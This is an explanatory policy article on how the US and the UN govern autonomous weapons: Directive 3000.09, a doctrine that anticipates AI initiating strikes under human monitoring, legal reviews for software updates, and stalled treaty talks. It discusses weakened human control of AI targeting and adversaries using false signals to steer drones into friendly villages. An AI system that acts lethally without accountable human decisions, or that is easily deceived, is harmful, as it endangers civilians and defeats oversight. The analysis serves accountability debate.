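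Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). It mostly assigns duties to people. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon it covers must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects.

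The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, including the resupply and evacuation vehicles, although a wrong decision by either could lead to a death. It may not apply to software that only recommends targets either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

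Outsiders also have little way to check whether the reviews take place. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. The October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office is a rare source of inside information. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office that helps teach those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

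In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans currently initiate actions, according to the doctrine. The chapter says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

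A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing the present, while the doctrine describes a possible future. But initiating strikes and monitoring them are very different for accountability. Investigators can examine an officer's decision to initiate a strike, whereas an officer who monitors fifty strikes and stops none may have agreed with all of them or may not have been watching.

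On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes software. It also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It leaves existing law and the new directive to determine who answers for an unlawful strike.

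The memorandum also requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that cannot refuse a use has a good argument that it should not answer for that use, but it should still answer for defects that it hid or should have found.

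The Pentagon's 90 days to produce the new directive ended on 3 September. It may have finished the directive without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but in early December the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies had been briefed and whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group had dedicated civilian-harm staff.

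His most original question was whether adversaries might cause an incident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. For example, an enemy might use false signals to lead an American drone into a friendly village. The enemy would bear much of the blame, but the host government might well hold the Americans responsible for using a drone that was so easy to deceive. A record of the drone's inputs could help show what had happened.

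Congress has focused more on organisation. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, which would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. A single commander would make it clearer who answers for preparing these systems. But a command that both promotes and tests the systems has a reason to be lenient.

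Only the Senate committee's bill included the provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress looked weak. The Pentagon is going ahead with a similar command and wants it working by October 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so new committee chairs will oversee most of this work.

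### When new software needs a new legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether the law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The review procedure suits a rifle, which stays much the same for decades, but software may change every week. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as well known that battlefield technology changes too fast for armed forces to keep up. Repeating the whole review for every update would leave troops with old software, but a single review at the start would soon be out of date.

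Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. The officials' review is separate from the legal review, but this list is useful for legal reviews too. The table applies it to the anti-tank weapon that may confuse a tank with a bulldozer.

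| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's screen | Ordinary software tests, unless the colours distinguish friend from enemy |
| Retraining on more recordings of the same tanks | Repeat the recognition tests; new review if mistakes exceed the reviewed level |
| Adding supply lorries to the target list | New review |
| Moving from empty desert to farmland, with the same software | New review |
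| The enemy disguises tanks as farm vehicles, with the same software | New review |

In the last two cases nobody has changed any code, so an army that asks for a review only when programmers release a new version would miss both.

Retraining is the hardest case. Lawyers and engineers could agree in advance on a measurable limit, such as the weapon mistaking no more than 1 per cent of farm vehicles for tanks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, a new version would need to complete about 300 independent tests on farm vehicles without mistaking any of them for a tank. If it passes, and nothing else on the list has changed, the earlier review could stand.

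Engineers should compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, not with the previous update. If the software starts with a mistake rate of 1 per cent and ten updates each add 0.3 percentage points, each change looks small, but the rate reaches 4 per cent.

Under Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, ExecutiveGov reports. Even that is slow for software. If a unit releases an update every two days, five newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers finish reviewing the first. Agreed limits would avoid most of this queue of reviews.

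The memo also requires a signed explanation for every request that officials reject, which makes it easy to find out who delayed a weapon and why. An army that cares about accountability should want equally good records of who approved a weapon, since an official who must justify only refusals has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

### The UN talks

International negotiators have worked on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted talks on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on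 AI killer robots* (2026).

The draft rules had already become weaker. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported in September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI selects. This requirement would have created an identifiable human decision before each strike, which the July drone attack lacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz found two further weaknesses in the experts' text before the conference. It would still be hard to hold anyone liable under that text once jamming had cut a drone off from its operators, and the text assigned no responsibility to manufacturers.

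The conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia, Israel and other arms producers opposed them. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding document, according to a Newsweek report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) points out that this wording leaves the instrument's content and legal status undecided.

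Countries that want a treaty sooner could write one elsewhere. Campaigners and willing governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. The mine treaty now has more than 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require members to keep decision records and name the person responsible for each launch, but it would not bind the countries that have done most to block a treaty.
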